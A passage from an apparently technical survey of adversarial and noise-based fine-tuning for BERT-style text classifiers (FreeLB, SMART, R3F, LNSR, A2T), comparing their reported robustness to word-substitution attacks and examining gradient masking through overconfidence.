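1. Draw a random perturbation δ₀, with each entry uniform between −ε/√N and ε/√N, where N is the number of entries.
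2. Run the network on X plus the current perturbation. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and add 1/K of it to a running total.
3. From the same backward pass, take the gradient with respect to the perturbation and use it for one PGD step of length α, followed by the projection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until they have run K times.
5. Update the weights once, using the total.

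The weights therefore move against the average gradient

(1/K) · [∇L(θ, X + δ₀, y) + … + ∇L(θ, X + δ_{K−1}, y)]

as if the batch contained K differently perturbed copies of each text. This explains the name, which is short for "free large-batch".

The model never trains on the last perturbation, δ_K, and the first one is random noise. Zhu and colleagues used K = 2 on the larger GLUE tasks and K = 3 on the smaller ones, so random noise supplies half of the training signal on the larger tasks and a third on the smaller ones. On SST-2, the film-review task, they set ε = 0.6 and α = 0.1. The random perturbation then has a length of about 0.35, and the model trains on it once before and once after an adversarial step of length 0.1. To first order, in a 19-word sentence with 1,024 numbers per embedding, this shorter step changes the loss about 40 times as much as the random part typically does.

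Dropout complicates the search for adversarial perturbations. Each pass normally drops different units, so each step attacks a slightly different network. FreeLB reuses the same dropout mask for all K steps. In the RoBERTa-large experiments, this raised the CoLA score from 69.3 to 71.1 and RTE accuracy from 87.1% to 88.1%.

#### Cost and results

FreeLB needs K forward and backward passes per update, where ordinary fine-tuning needs one, so training takes roughly two to three times as long.

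On the GLUE test sets, FreeLB raised BERT-base's overall score from 78.3 to 79.4. Accuracy rose from 66.4% to 70.1% on RTE but fell from 84.8% to 83.5% on MRPC. RoBERTa-large's overall score rose from 88.5 to 88.8, but both scores come from ensembles of several models. The FreeLB ensemble had seven models per task.

Single RoBERTa-large models showed larger gains on the development sets. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, FreeLB raised the median score over five runs from 67.6 to 71.1 on CoLA and from 85.6% to 88.1% on RTE. Ordinary PGD training with the same number and size of steps reached 69.7 on CoLA and 87.4% on RTE. RTE has only 276 development examples, so FreeLB's gain there amounts to about seven more correct answers.

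Zhu and colleagues measured robustness only in embedding space. They took development examples that all their models classified correctly and used up to 2,000 PGD steps to search near each one for the largest increase in loss. On CoLA, the median increase was 0.0006 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.0001 after FreeLB. They also call an attacker who perturbs embeddings "strictly stronger" than one who edits text, because embeddings allow changes that text does not. This is true if the attacker can move embeddings any distance, but with a norm bound of 0.15 to 0.6 for a whole text, the attacker may be unable to replace even one word.

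The paper has no control that replaces the adversarial steps with random noise. Random noise already makes up a large part of the perturbations FreeLB trains on, so the paper's results can't show how much the adversarial steps contribute.

### SMART, ALUM and TA-VAT

SMART keeps the ordinary loss on clean text and adds two penalties. The first is virtual adversarial training, with the KL divergence summed in both directions and a bound on the perturbation's maximum norm. Jiang and colleagues set the bound to 0.00001 and searched for the perturbation with a single gradient step.

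The second penalty compares the model's predictions on unperturbed inputs with those from a running average of its earlier weights, and discourages updates that change the predictions too much at once.

With BERT-base, SMART raised RTE accuracy from 63.5% to 71.2%. The adversarial penalty alone also gave 71.2%, and the second penalty alone gave 70.8%. The adversarial penalty mattered more on MNLI, a similar task with 393,000 training examples, where accuracy was 84.5% with ordinary fine-tuning and 85.6% with SMART. There, the adversarial penalty alone gave 85.4%, and the second penalty alone gave 84.8%.

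ALUM (2020) uses virtual adversarial training during pre-training as well as fine-tuning. Token-aware virtual adversarial training (TA-VAT), also from 2020, gives each token's perturbation its own size limit and starts the search from perturbations accumulated for the same token in other texts.

### R3F: the same penalty with random noise

Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, removed the adversarial search from SMART. Their method, R3F, draws random noise z, adds it to the embeddings, and minimises

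L(θ, x, y) + λ · [ KL(p(· | x), p(· | x + z)) + KL(p(· | x + z), p(· | x)) ]

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Each entry of z comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ or a uniform one between −σ and σ, with σ = 0.00001. R3F also drops SMART's second penalty. A variant called R4F limits how strongly the top layer can amplify changes in the representation.

Aghajanyan and colleagues designed R3F and R4F to prevent what they call representational collapse, in which fine-tuning on one task destroys information in the hidden states that other tasks could use. To measure it, they fine-tuned RoBERTa on SST-2, froze it, and trained a new linear layer on top for each of six other GLUE tasks. Either R3F or R4F gave the best result on each task, ahead of SMART and ordinary fine-tuning.

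Aghajanyan and colleagues report that R3F matches or beats SMART and FreeLB on GLUE itself, but their evidence is weaker than this suggests. For RoBERTa-large, their main comparison sets the best of ten R3F runs against figures from the other papers, and FreeLB's figures are medians of five runs. On CoLA, R3F's best run scored 71.2 and FreeLB's median was 71.1, but R3F's median was 70.6. On RTE, R3F's best run reached 88.5%, below the 92.0% that Jiang and colleagues had reported for SMART. On SST-2, R3F's median was 96.2%, slightly below the 96.4% of ordinary fine-tuning. When Aghajanyan and colleagues ran SMART themselves on three tasks, R3F had both the higher median and the higher maximum.

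*Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse* (2022) compares its method with R3F but not with FreeLB or SMART, on the grounds that R3F had outperformed both.

R3F takes little enough compute to use on tasks where the model writes text. Adding it to the fine-tuning of BART, a text-generating model, raised the score for summarising news articles from 44.16 to 44.38 and for Reddit posts from 24.19 to 30.31. The scores measure how many words the summary shares with one written by a person.

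### LNSR: penalising noise in every layer

Hua and colleagues began by adding Gaussian noise, 5% as long as the original vector, to the output of one layer of BERT-large and measuring how far it moved the outputs of later layers. The effect shrank quickly in the lower layers but became erratic in the upper ones. Models whose upper layers reacted less usually had higher accuracy.

Their method, layer-wise noise stability regularisation (LNSR), turns this into a penalty. Write xᵇ for the input of layer b and f^{b,r} for the part of the network from layer b to layer r. LNSR adds Gaussian noise ε to xᵇ and adds to the ordinary loss

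λ_b · ‖f^{b,b}(xᵇ + ε) − f^{b,b}(xᵇ)‖² + … + λ_L · ‖f^{b,L}(xᵇ + ε) − f^{b,L}(xᵇ)‖²

where L is the last layer. R3F compares only the final predictions, while LNSR penalises the change in every layer from b upwards. The noise can enter at any layer. Every position they tried beat ordinary fine-tuning, and the lower ones usually worked best, so the main experiments add it at the bottom of the network.

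*Improving Pre-trained Language Model Fine-tuning with Noise Stability Regularization* (Hua, Li and colleagues, 2022) extended the comparison to FreeLB and RoBERTa-large. The table gives average development scores over 25 runs.

| Model | Task | Ordinary | SMART | FreeLB | LNSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | RTE | 70.1 | 72.2 | 71.9 | 73.3 |
| BERT-large | MRPC | 87.6 | 87.9 | 87.9 | 88.5 |
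| BERT-large | CoLA | 60.5 | 63.2 | 63.4 | 63.4 |
| BERT-large | STS-B | 89.4 | 90.1 | 90.3 | 90.2 |
| RoBERTa-large | RTE | 81.0 | 82.4 | 82.9 | 81.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | MRPC | 88.5 | 88.6 | 89.7 | 88.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | CoLA | 65.3 | 65.8 | 64.9 | 65.3 |
| RoBERTa-large | STS-B | 91.3 | 91.9 | 91.9 | 92.0 |

With BERT-large, LNSR beat FreeLB on RTE by 1.4 points, about three times the standard error from run-to-run variation. With RoBERTa-large, FreeLB beat LNSR on the same task by the same margin, about two and a half standard errors, so neither kind of perturbation is consistently better. The gain on STS-B with RoBERTa-large may not be real, because another table in the same paper lists ordinary fine-tuning at 92.0 instead of 91.3.

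### What random noise saves

Aghajanyan and colleagues counted passes through the network per update, treating a backward pass as equal to two forward ones.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Total, in forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| R3F | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| SMART or FreeLB, one search step | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| SMART or FreeLB, three search steps | 4 | 4 | 12 |

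By this count, R3F uses a third less computation than a method with one search step and two thirds less than a method with three. The figures somewhat overstate the computation for FreeLB, which trains on perturbations as it finds them and so needs K passes in each direction for K steps, rather than K + 1. Its total is 6 with K = 2 and 9 with K = 3.

These figures may also understate the compute R3F needs. The penalty depends on the weights through both the clean and the noisy prediction. Unless the trainer treats the noisy prediction as fixed, the gradient has to go back through both copies of the network, which brings the total close to the equivalent of 6 forward passes, no less than FreeLB with two steps. Aghajanyan and colleagues also timed training on SST-2 and found R3F faster, but they measured the time until the best checkpoint, which depends on how many updates a method needs as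 well as how long each one takes.

For LNSR, Hua and colleagues estimated only the computation needed to generate the noise. Drawing Gaussian numbers takes almost none, while they assumed ten search steps for adversarial methods, although SMART takes one and FreeLB two or three. LNSR still requires running the network on both clean and noisy inputs, much as R3F does.

### How can random noise keep up?

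The dimension argument from the section on 1995 to 2017 implies that random noise should be far weaker than an adversarial perturbation of the same length. But a trainer can compensate with larger noise, a larger λ, or both. This could explain LNSR's results, since its noise is fairly large and its penalty has its own weight.

It can't explain R3F, which uses the same 0.00001 as SMART and similar values of λ. In a two-class model, the two-way KL divergence for a small perturbation is approximately p(1 − p) times the squared change in the score, where p is the probability of the first class. If p is 0.5 and the gradient of the score with respect to the embeddings has length 10, R3F's noise typically changes the score by 0.0001, which gives a divergence of about 0.0000000025. Under the same assumptions, SMART's perturbation could produce a divergence of at most about 0.00008 for a text of 30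 tokens with 1,024 numbers each. Both penalties look negligible next to an ordinary loss, which might be 0.1, yet both papers report gains.

Dropout is a possible explanation. Aghajanyan and colleagues fine-tuned with a dropout rate of 0.1. If the clean and noisy passes drop different units, dropout changes the predictions far more than the noise does, and R3F mainly trains the model to give the same answer whichever units are dropped. SMART's penalty might work partly in the same way. Neither paper tested this, though they could have done so by setting the noise to zero and keeping the penalty.

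#### A penalty or just noisy inputs

Hua and colleagues tested whether the explicit penalty matters by comparing LNSR with BERT-large trained on noisy representations using only the ordinary loss. The 2022 paper adds a second kind of noise, which moves each token's embedding only in directions spanned by its differences from the embeddings of its ten nearest neighbours.

| Task | Ordinary | Gaussian noise alone | Gaussian noise with penalty | Neighbour noise alone | Neighbour noise with penalty |
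|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 70.1 | 70.6 | 73.3 | 73.1 | 74.3 |
| MRPC | 87.6 | 88.0 | 88.5 | 87.4 | 87.9 |
| CoLA | 60.5 | 60.2 | 63.4 | 61.6 | 63.4 |
| STS-B | 89.4 | 89.3 | 90.2 | 90.1 | 90.3 |

Gaussian noise alone hardly helped, and training for an extra epoch did about as well. With the consistency penalty added, the same noise improved results on every task. This is the best evidence that the penalty adds a benefit beyond that of noisy inputs, though the paper reports only one version of noise-only training per task, and stronger noise might have done better.

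The mathematics gives some reasons to expect a difference. For a model f with one input and Gaussian noise ξ of variance s, the average penalty is

average of (f(x + ξ) − f(x))² ≈ s·(f′)² + ¾·s²·(f″)²

The first term in LNSR's penalty also appears in Bishop's. Training on noisy inputs produces another term that can be negative. Bishop could ignore that term only by assuming plenty of data, and RTE is a small dataset. Both terms in LNSR's penalty are squares, so neither can be negative. Unlike training on noisy inputs, the penalty needs no labels, and its weight can be increased without increasing the noise. LNSR also applies the penalty to every layer, so the experiment doesn't show which of these differences matters.

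#### Which directions matter

However, neighbour noise without the penalty did almost as well on RTE as Gaussian noise with it. If the ten neighbour directions were unrelated to the gradient, restricting noise to them without changing its length wouldn't change its typical effect on the loss. The restricted noise has a larger effect only if the model is unusually sensitive to moves towards neighbouring words. That is plausible, but Sato and colleagues found almost no benefit from moving words towards random neighbours in their LSTM.

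Hua and colleagues' broader explanation is that an adversarial perturbation prepares the model for one worst-case direction that real text may never take, while random noise covers many directions and is more like natural variation. They cite other research on the conflict between adversarial robustness and robustness to natural variation. Their own experiments measure only final scores, so the explanation remains a conjecture for text.

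The type of perturbation may also matter little, because almost any regulariser helps on such small datasets. The 2022 comparison includes Mixout, which randomly resets weights to their pretrained values during fine-tuning and does not perturb embeddings. With BERT-large on CoLA, Mixout scored 63.1, SMART 63.2, and FreeLB and LNSR 63.4, compared with 60.5 for ordinary fine-tuning. SMART's second penalty, which also does not perturb embeddings, produced nearly all of SMART's gain on RTE. If methods this different score about the same, the tasks are poorly suited to distinguishing the effects of random noise from those of adversarial perturbations. Deciding between the explanations would require an experiment that changes only the direction of the perturbation and keeps its length, the penalty and the penalty's weight fixed, but none of these papers reports one.

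### A tie in 2026

Researchers still choose between FreeLB and a consistency penalty that takes less compute. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry to a competition in which models judge whether an argument is logically valid, regardless of how believable its conclusion is. One subtask adds irrelevant premises, which the model must also identify. The ranking score rewards accuracy and penalises models whose answers depend on believability.

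Shaikh and colleagues fine-tuned a BERT-type model and combined several loss terms. On one subtask, ordinary fine-tuning scored 45.99. A version with FreeLB, which also used squared error to penalise differences between a simply worded argument and a more complicated rewording of it, scored 57.53. The same version without FreeLB scored 45.03. Replacing FreeLB with a KL penalty, which compared the model's predictions for the two wordings and involved no noise, also gave 57.53. Because FreeLB needs several passes per update, they dropped it when they moved to a larger model, which scored 100 with the KL penalty.

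The tie is less informative than it seems. The reported accuracies are consistent with a test set of 190 arguments, on which each version made one mistake and ordinary fine-tuning made two. The ranking formula turns that one extra mistake into a gap of more than 11 points.

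## 2021 to 2026: comparisons with adversarial data augmentation

Adversarial data augmentation trains a classifier on the kind of text an attacker would submit, while embedding-space adversarial training uses vectors that may not match any text, so augmentation might be expected to protect better against word-substitution attacks. Until 2021 this was hard to check, because researchers mostly tested their own defences under their own attack settings. Two comparisons then reached opposite conclusions. *Searching for an Effective Defender* ranked a variant of FreeLB above augmentation, whereas *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2022) found that perturbing embeddings produced the least robust classifiers.

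### The same limits for every attacker

An attacker with unlimited queries and unlimited changes beats almost any defence, so *Searching for an Effective Defender* sets four limits:

- The altered text must have a similarity of at least 0.84 to the original, according to a separate sentence encoder.
- The attacker can try at most 50 replacements for each word.
- The attacker can change at most 30% of the words in an AG's News article and 10% of those in an IMDB review.
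- The number of queries can't exceed 50 times the number of words.

An average AG's News text has 44 words, so the attacker can change 13 of them and make 2,200 queries. An average IMDB review has 208 words, which allows about 20 changes and 10,400 queries.

Under the benchmark's rules, the defender also cannot see the attacker's synonym list. Attackers get their synonyms from word vectors that keep antonyms apart, while defences that need a list have to build it from ordinary GloVe vectors. Even so, about 70% of the words in the defender's list also appear in the attacker's, and for those words the attacker's list contains 73% of the defender's synonyms.

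Augmentation has an advantage in this comparison because the trainer must choose an attack to generate the altered texts, and so knows something about the attacks the model will face. FreeLB and PGD do not require this knowledge.

All the classifiers in the table are BERT models, and each attack was run on 1,000 test texts. TextBugger mixes word replacements with deliberate misspellings. The figures are accuracies in percent.

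| Dataset | Training | Clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | Ordinary | 94.5 | 19.1 | 23.5 | 27.2 |
| AG's News | Adversarial augmentation | 94.4 | 38.6 | 43.3 | 42.9 |
| AG's News | PGD | 94.7 | 24.8 | 26.7 | 39.4 |
| AG's News | FreeLB | 94.7 | 31.6 | 32.9 | 43.9 |
| AG's News | FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 51.5 | 55.9 | 41.8 |
| IMDB | Ordinary | 92.1 | 10.3 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
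| IMDB | Adversarial augmentation | 91.9 | 19.0 | 16.1 | 7.4 |
| IMDB | PGD | 93.2 | 26.0 | 18.9 | 21.0 |
| IMDB | FreeLB | 93.0 | 29.4 | 22.9 | 21.7 |
| IMDB | FreeLB++ | 93.2 | 45.3 | 42.9 | 39.9 |

Augmentation did better than ordinary FreeLB on AG's News under TextFooler and TextBugger, but FreeLB did better on IMDB under all three attacks. This may be because IMDB reviews are longer than the news items. The number of possible substitutions grows exponentially with text length, so augmentation covers a much smaller share of the possible attacks on reviews than on news items.

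FreeLB++, the variant that the benchmark introduces, beat augmentation in five of the six tests. The exception was BERT-Attack on AG's News, where FreeLB++ scored 41.8% and augmentation 42.9%. With 1,000 texts, each figure has a sampling error of about 1.6 points, so this gap could easily be due to chance. More surprisingly, FreeLB++ didn't improve on ordinary FreeLB in this test, after beating it by 20 points under TextFooler. RanMASK, which hides random words, had the best score under BERT-Attack on AG's News, at 49.5%, but its clean accuracy was only 91.7%.

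### Removing the norm bound

FreeLB++ removes FreeLB's projection step, which shrinks perturbations that exceed the norm bound, so only the number and size of the steps limit how large a perturbation can get. It also takes more steps than FreeLB, with 30 on AG's News and 10 on IMDB.

*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) gives the benchmark's default settings as a step of 0.03 and a starting magnitude of 0.05. If FreeLB++ used the same values, its perturbations could reach a length of 0.95 on AG's News and 0.35 on IMDB.

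The researchers varied the bound for both PGD and FreeLB to see its effect. The clean accuracies suggest that they did this on AG's News.

| Norm bound | PGD, clean | PGD, TextFooler | PGD, BERT-Attack | FreeLB, clean | FreeLB, TextFooler | FreeLB, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 94.9 | 21.8 | 31.5 | 95.4 | 30.5 | 43.6 |
| 0.1 | 95.3 | 43.6 | 45.1 | 95.5 | 36.1 | 40.0 |
| 1 | 95.2 | 45.2 | 45.3 | 94.9 | 45.8 | 42.5 |
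| None | 95.2 | 45.2 | 45.3 | 94.9 | 45.8 | 42.5 |

Raising the bound on perturbation length from 0.01 to 0.1 doubled PGD's accuracy under TextFooler. A bound of 1 gave the same results as no bound, perhaps because the perturbations never got that long. For FreeLB under BERT-Attack, changing the bound made no clear difference.

The benchmark describes 0.01 as a typical bound on perturbation size and cites FreeLB as the example, but Zhu and colleagues used bounds of 0.15 to 0.6 in the original FreeLB experiments. The version of FreeLB that FreeLB++ beat may therefore have been weaker than the original. If so, some of the improvement came only from returning to perturbation sizes that the original experiments had already used.

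Without the bound, clean accuracy peaked at five steps for both methods. Accuracy under attack peaked at ten steps for PGD and 30 for FreeLB, then fell as steps were added. The researchers suggest that a few steps explore too little of the embedding space to prepare the model for a strong attack, and that too many produce points unlike any real example. Thirty steps take ten times as much computation per update as FreeLB with K = 3.

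### Synonym lists and voting

DNE, ASCC and SAFER, the defences that train or predict with a list of synonyms, did much worse in this benchmark than in their original papers. When the researchers let them use the attacker's list, accuracy under TextFooler on AG's News rose from 28.7% to 44.9% for DNE, from 28.2% to 39.0% for ASCC and from 31.8% to 46.6% for SAFER. Much of their advantage therefore depended on knowing which words the attacker would use, which a real defender seldom knows. Even with the list, all three scored below FreeLB++, which reached 51.5%.

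SAFER and RanMASK both classify randomly altered copies of a text and combine the predictions. The benchmark does this by averaging the classifier's scores. When each copy counted as one vote instead, SAFER's accuracy under TextFooler rose from 31.8% to 78.6%. RanMASK's accuracy rose from 21.5% to 68.6% when it hid 5% of the words, and from 37.9% to 47.9% when it hid 90%.

The underlying classifier is the same whether the copies' scores are averaged or the copies vote, but with voting the attacker sees only the share of copies that chose each class. Suppose all 100 copies vote for "sports", and replacing one word makes every copy slightly less sure without changing its vote. The attacker still sees 100% and tries another word, although this replacement could have been the first step of a successful attack. The researchers therefore recommend averaging scores in comparisons, since few attacks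 were designed for votes. Hiding these small changes is a form of gradient masking, which also turned out to affect some adversarially trained models.

### Making augmentation affordable

Most earlier studies of adversarial augmentation tested the trained model only on the attack that generated its training texts. In *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, Yoo and Qi (2021) wanted to train against one attack and test against others. Generating the altered texts took too much computation, so their method, Attacking to Training (A2T), uses a faster attack.

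TextFooler ranks words by deleting each one in turn, which takes one pass through the network per word. A2T ranks all the words after a single forward and backward pass. It scores each word by adding up the absolute values of the components of the loss gradient with respect to that word's embedding. If the gradient is (−0.3, 0.4) for "superb" and (0.1, −0.1) for "acting", the scores are 0.7 and 0.2, and the attack tries to replace "superb" first. A2T takes synonyms from lists prepared in advance. To check that the altered text is similar to the original, it uses a smaller network than TextFooler's, which needs a tenth of the memory.

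Attacking 1,000 IMDB reviews took 17,268 seconds with TextFooler, 8,760 seconds with a version of TextFooler that uses the gradient for ranking, and 5,988 seconds with A2T, which is still about six seconds per review.

Training then works like this:

1. Train on the unaltered texts for one epoch, meaning one pass through the data.
2. Attack randomly ordered training texts until the number of successful attacks equals 20% of the training set. Skip texts on which the attack fails.
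3. Train for one epoch on the original and altered texts together, with equal weight on the two losses.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 twice more, attacking the current model each time.

For 20,000 IMDB reviews, step 2 requires 4,000 successful attacks per epoch. At six seconds each, the attacks for three epochs would take at least 20 hours, compared with about 58 hours for TextFooler. Yoo and Qi chose to attack only 20% of the texts because altering fewer texts often gave better results.

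A variant, A2T-MLM, uses BERT to suggest replacement words that fit the context. Training a model on either attack reduced that attack's success rate by up to 70%, and also reduced the success rate of the other attack.

A2T sometimes improved accuracy on ordinary text too, while A2T-MLM tended to reduce it. A replacement word that fits the context may still change the meaning, leaving the altered text with the wrong label.

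In another test, classifiers trained with A2T correctly labeled over 70% of altered IMDB and Yelp reviews that had fooled the ordinary BERT model. The ordinary model scores 0% on these reviews by definition, and the reviews weren't altered to fool the A2T classifiers, so the result is weak evidence of how well those classifiers would resist an attack aimed at them.

Yoo and Qi also compared A2T with back-translation and SSMBA, which masks words and has a language model fill the gaps. Neither of these augmentation methods looks for texts that fool the classifier, but both sometimes made it harder to attack. On the small MR dataset, they also sometimes made it easier to attack.

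### The opposite ranking

Altinisik and colleagues compared all three approaches on IMDB and MR. Their embedding-space methods were PGD with the ordinary loss and a method called LDS, which penalises the difference between clean and perturbed predictions, much like virtual adversarial training.

They attacked each model with TextFooler, A2T, BAE and PSO. BAE replaces words with BERT's suggestions, and PSO steers a population of altered texts towards successful ones. The table gives the mean success rate of the four attacks (lower is better), clean accuracy, and the time to fine-tune for four epochs.

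| Training | Attack success, IMDB | Attack success, MR | Clean, IMDB | Clean, MR | Minutes, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 63.8% | 62.0% | 93.5% | 85.3% | 79 |
| SSMBA | 61.0% | 60.3% | 93.5% | 85.2% | 113 |
| Back-translation | 41.6% | 56.5% | 93.4% | 85.0% | 210 |
| A2T | 59.5% | 56.1% | 92.6% | 83.6% | 1,600 |
| A2T-MLM | 49.2% | 57.2% | 92.7% | 83.9% | 1,494 |
| BERT-Attack | 52.6% | 56.1% | 92.6% | 84.6% | 1,495 |
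| LDS on embeddings | 71.4% | 61.5% | 93.2% | 86.5% | 163 |
| PGD on embeddings | 66.2% | 60.5% | 93.8% | 86.6% | 158 |

On IMDB, attacks succeeded slightly more often against the model trained with PGD than against ordinary BERT. On MR, PGD helped by only 1.5 points. All three kinds of adversarial augmentation did better than PGD on both datasets.

Back-translation, a form of plain augmentation, gave the lowest attack success rate on IMDB, 41.6%, and was within half a point of the best method on MR. The IMDB result contradicts the conclusion of Altinisik and colleagues that adversarial augmentation gives better robustness than plain augmentation. They suggest that long reviews make it easier for the translation system to produce good and varied paraphrases. If so, a wide range of rewordings may protect a classifier better than rewordings chosen to fool it.

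#### Clean accuracy

PGD on embeddings had the highest clean accuracy on both datasets, and the three kinds of adversarial augmentation had the lowest. The pattern held for models trained on MR and tested on Yelp reviews, where PGD scored 88.2%, ordinary BERT 87.1% and A2T 83.6%. LDS scored only 81.8% on Yelp, although it did nearly as well as PGD on MR. PGD's gain of 0.3 points on IMDB is about twice the sampling error for 25,000 reviews. Its gain of 1.3 points on MR is close to the sampling error for a test set of about 1,000 snippets.

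Altinisik and colleagues believed they were the first to report that embedding perturbations improve a language model's accuracy on ordinary text, although Miyato and colleagues had found this in 2016 and Zhu and colleagues in 2019. To explain the improvement, they looked at whether individual units in BERT specialise in parts of speech. They listed the words that most activated the units linked to each part of speech and counted how many belonged to it. For adjectives, the count was 2 of 15 words with ordinary training and 6 of 10 with PGD, but for past-tense verbs it fell from 5 of 5 to 0 of 5. The lists are too short and the results too mixed to support an explanation.

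#### Cost

Fine-tuning with PGD took twice as long as ordinary fine-tuning, and fine-tuning with A2T took 20 times as long, nearly 27 hours on IMDB. Back-translation took 2.7 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning. Its texts don't depend on the model being trained, so it only has to generate them once, before training starts.

The time for PGD looks low. Altinisik and colleagues attribute the difference to one additional backward pass, but their algorithm makes three search passes, one clean pass and one pass on the final perturbation, so it should take closer to five times as long as ordinary fine-tuning. That would still be about a quarter of the time A2T takes. FreeLB++ with 30 steps would lose most of this speed advantage.

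### Why the rankings differ

Altinisik and colleagues ran PGD with a norm bound of 0.003 and three search steps. FreeLB++ had no bound, and by the estimate above its perturbations could be about 300 times as long. This difference is the most likely reason that PGD gave so little protection in their tests.

*Searching for an Effective Defender* supports this with an experiment that varied the bound. Under TextFooler, PGD with a bound of 0.01 reached 21.8% accuracy, compared with 19.1% for ordinary BERT and 38.6% for augmentation. Raising the bound to 0.1 was alone enough to put PGD ahead of augmentation, at 43.6%. The bound of 0.003 is smaller than any in that experiment.

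But Altinisik and colleagues found that the perturbations noticeably changed how easy the model was to attack, which tiny ones shouldn't do. Their results also differed greatly between attacks, which the averages don't show. The table gives attack success rates on IMDB.

| Attack | Ordinary BERT | Back-translation | A2T | PGD on embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 80.6% | 45.9% | 86.5% | 94.7% |
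| A2T | 59.5% | 36.4% | 51.1% | 43.0% |
| BAE | 68.8% | 41.4% | 65.0% | 61.0% |
| PSO | 46.4% | 42.8% | 35.3% | 66.2% |

PGD training made the model much easier to fool with TextFooler and PSO, but harder to fool with A2T. The PGD-trained model resisted A2T better than a model trained on that attack. A perturbation of 0.003 is unlikely to have caused such large changes in both directions. The paper gives a single figure for each model, so some of these changes may reflect chance differences between training runs.

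The set-ups also differed in other ways. The four attack limits apply only in the benchmark, and IMDB is the only dataset the two comparisons share. The models may also have differed, since Altinisik and colleagues report using BERT-small, but any difference can't have been large, because their ordinary model's 85.3% on MR is close to the 85.1% Raina and colleagues got with BERT-base. Neither paper repeats Altinisik and colleagues' tests with a larger bound, so perturbation size remains a plausible explanation that no shared experiment has confirmed.

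### When attacks lose their signal

Raina and colleagues showed how easily gradient masking can inflate accuracy under attack by making a classifier overconfident.

They divided the classifier's scores by a number T, called the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. For example, a review with a score of 2 for positive and 0 for negative has a positive probability of 0.88. If an attacker replaces a word and the positive score falls to 1.2, the probability drops to 0.77, so the attacker knows the change helped. With T = 0.01, the two positive scores become 200 and 120, and the computer rounds both probabilities to exactly 1, so the attacker no longer sees any effect.

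Dividing all scores by the same positive number never changes which class has the highest score. The overconfident classifier therefore gives the same answer as the original on every text, and the two have the same adversarial examples. Yet when Raina and colleagues divided the scores of DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, in this way, its accuracy on film-review snippets under the TextFooler attack rose from 17.8% to 54.4%.

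To check that the attacks were misdirected, they compared how TextFooler ranked the words of each text for the two versions of the model. The correlation between the rankings was only 0.29. With two classes and exact arithmetic, a different temperature shouldn't change the ranking of words by how much deleting each one lowers the probability, so rounding probably caused much of the damage.

#### Overconfidence by accident

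A training method can have the same effect without anyone intending it. Raina and colleagues first noticed it in a method called DDi-AT, which finds several adversarial perturbations of each text's embeddings and combines their gradients to choose the weight update. It seemed extremely robust. The cause turned out to be an implementation detail, which scaled the gradient for the weights to a fixed length at every update. (This is different from scaling the gradient for the perturbation, which is a normal part of PGD.)

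Adding this scaling to ordinary training, with no perturbations, raised the model's average confidence from 97.1% to 99.96% on clean texts and from 86.0% to 99.9% on adversarial ones. It also raised accuracy under TextFooler to 47.2%.

#### The temperature test

An attacker can undo the effect in three steps:

1. Choose a temperature that makes the model's probabilities match its actual accuracy as well as possible on a set of labelled texts.
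2. Attack the model using the rescaled probabilities.
3. Submit the altered texts to the original model.

This requires the model's scores but not its weights. The table gives accuracy under two attacks before and after the rescaling. "Scaled" means training scaled the weight gradients. The augmented model trained on texts from DeepWordBug, an attack that introduces misspellings.

| Training | TextFooler, before | TextFooler, after | PWWS, before | PWWS, after |
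|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.8% | 17.8% | 20.4% | 20.5% |
| Augmentation | 22.4% | 22.4% | 26.1% | 26.0% |
| PGD | 19.9% | 19.9% | 26.7% | 26.7% |
| FreeLB | 19.5% | 19.5% | 24.6% | 24.4% |
| Ordinary, scaled | 47.2% | 18.8% | 53.0% | 21.4% |
| PGD, scaled | 58.0% | 17.7% | 64.5% | 25.2% |
| ASCC, scaled | 54.3% | 15.1% | 64.0% | 23.5% |
| DDi-AT | 56.5% | 18.4% | 61.1% | 23.1% |

Under TextFooler attacks, the models that had seemed two or three times as robust as the rest were only about as robust as models trained ordinarily. Models trained with FreeLB or augmentation also falsely appeared robust when training scaled the weight gradients.

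Testing DDi-AT only on adversarial texts found by attacking an ordinary model would have missed most of its vulnerability. With TextFooler, its accuracy was 52.5% on those texts, compared with 18.4% in the temperature test.

#### What survived

PGD, FreeLB and augmentation kept their full gains without the scaling, but those gains were small. FreeLB added 1.7 points under TextFooler and about 4 under PWWS. Augmentation did roughly as well as PGD against these two attacks, neither of which had supplied its training texts. Against DeepWordBug, which had supplied training texts, augmentation scored 37.4%, far ahead of PGD at 26.1% and FreeLB at 24.5%.

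The ranking again varied between datasets in further comparisons by Raina and colleagues, although they report these without the temperature test. On AG's News, accuracy under TextFooler was 31.6% with ordinary training, 33.9% with augmentation, 44.1% with FreeLB and 45.9% with PGD. Under DeepWordBug, PGD (57.0%) roughly matched augmentation (56.4%). On a dataset of tweets labelled by emotion, none of the three methods protected against TextFooler, and only augmentation helped against DeepWordBug.

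FreeLB with five search steps therefore passed the temperature test on film reviews. Raina and colleagues didn't test FreeLB++, which uses 30 steps, so it's unclear how much of FreeLB++'s lead is real.

There is some reason to suspect that FreeLB++'s gains come from overconfidence. Making DeBERTa overconfident raised its accuracy by 37 points under TextFooler but by only 6 under BAE, which uses BERT to generate replacement words. Similarly, on AG's News, FreeLB++ beat FreeLB by 20 points under TextFooler but not at all under BERT-Attack, which also uses BERT for replacements. The IMDB results don't fit this pattern, because FreeLB++ was 18 points ahead there under BERT-Attack too. A temperature test on FreeLB++ would be easy to run and would settle the question.

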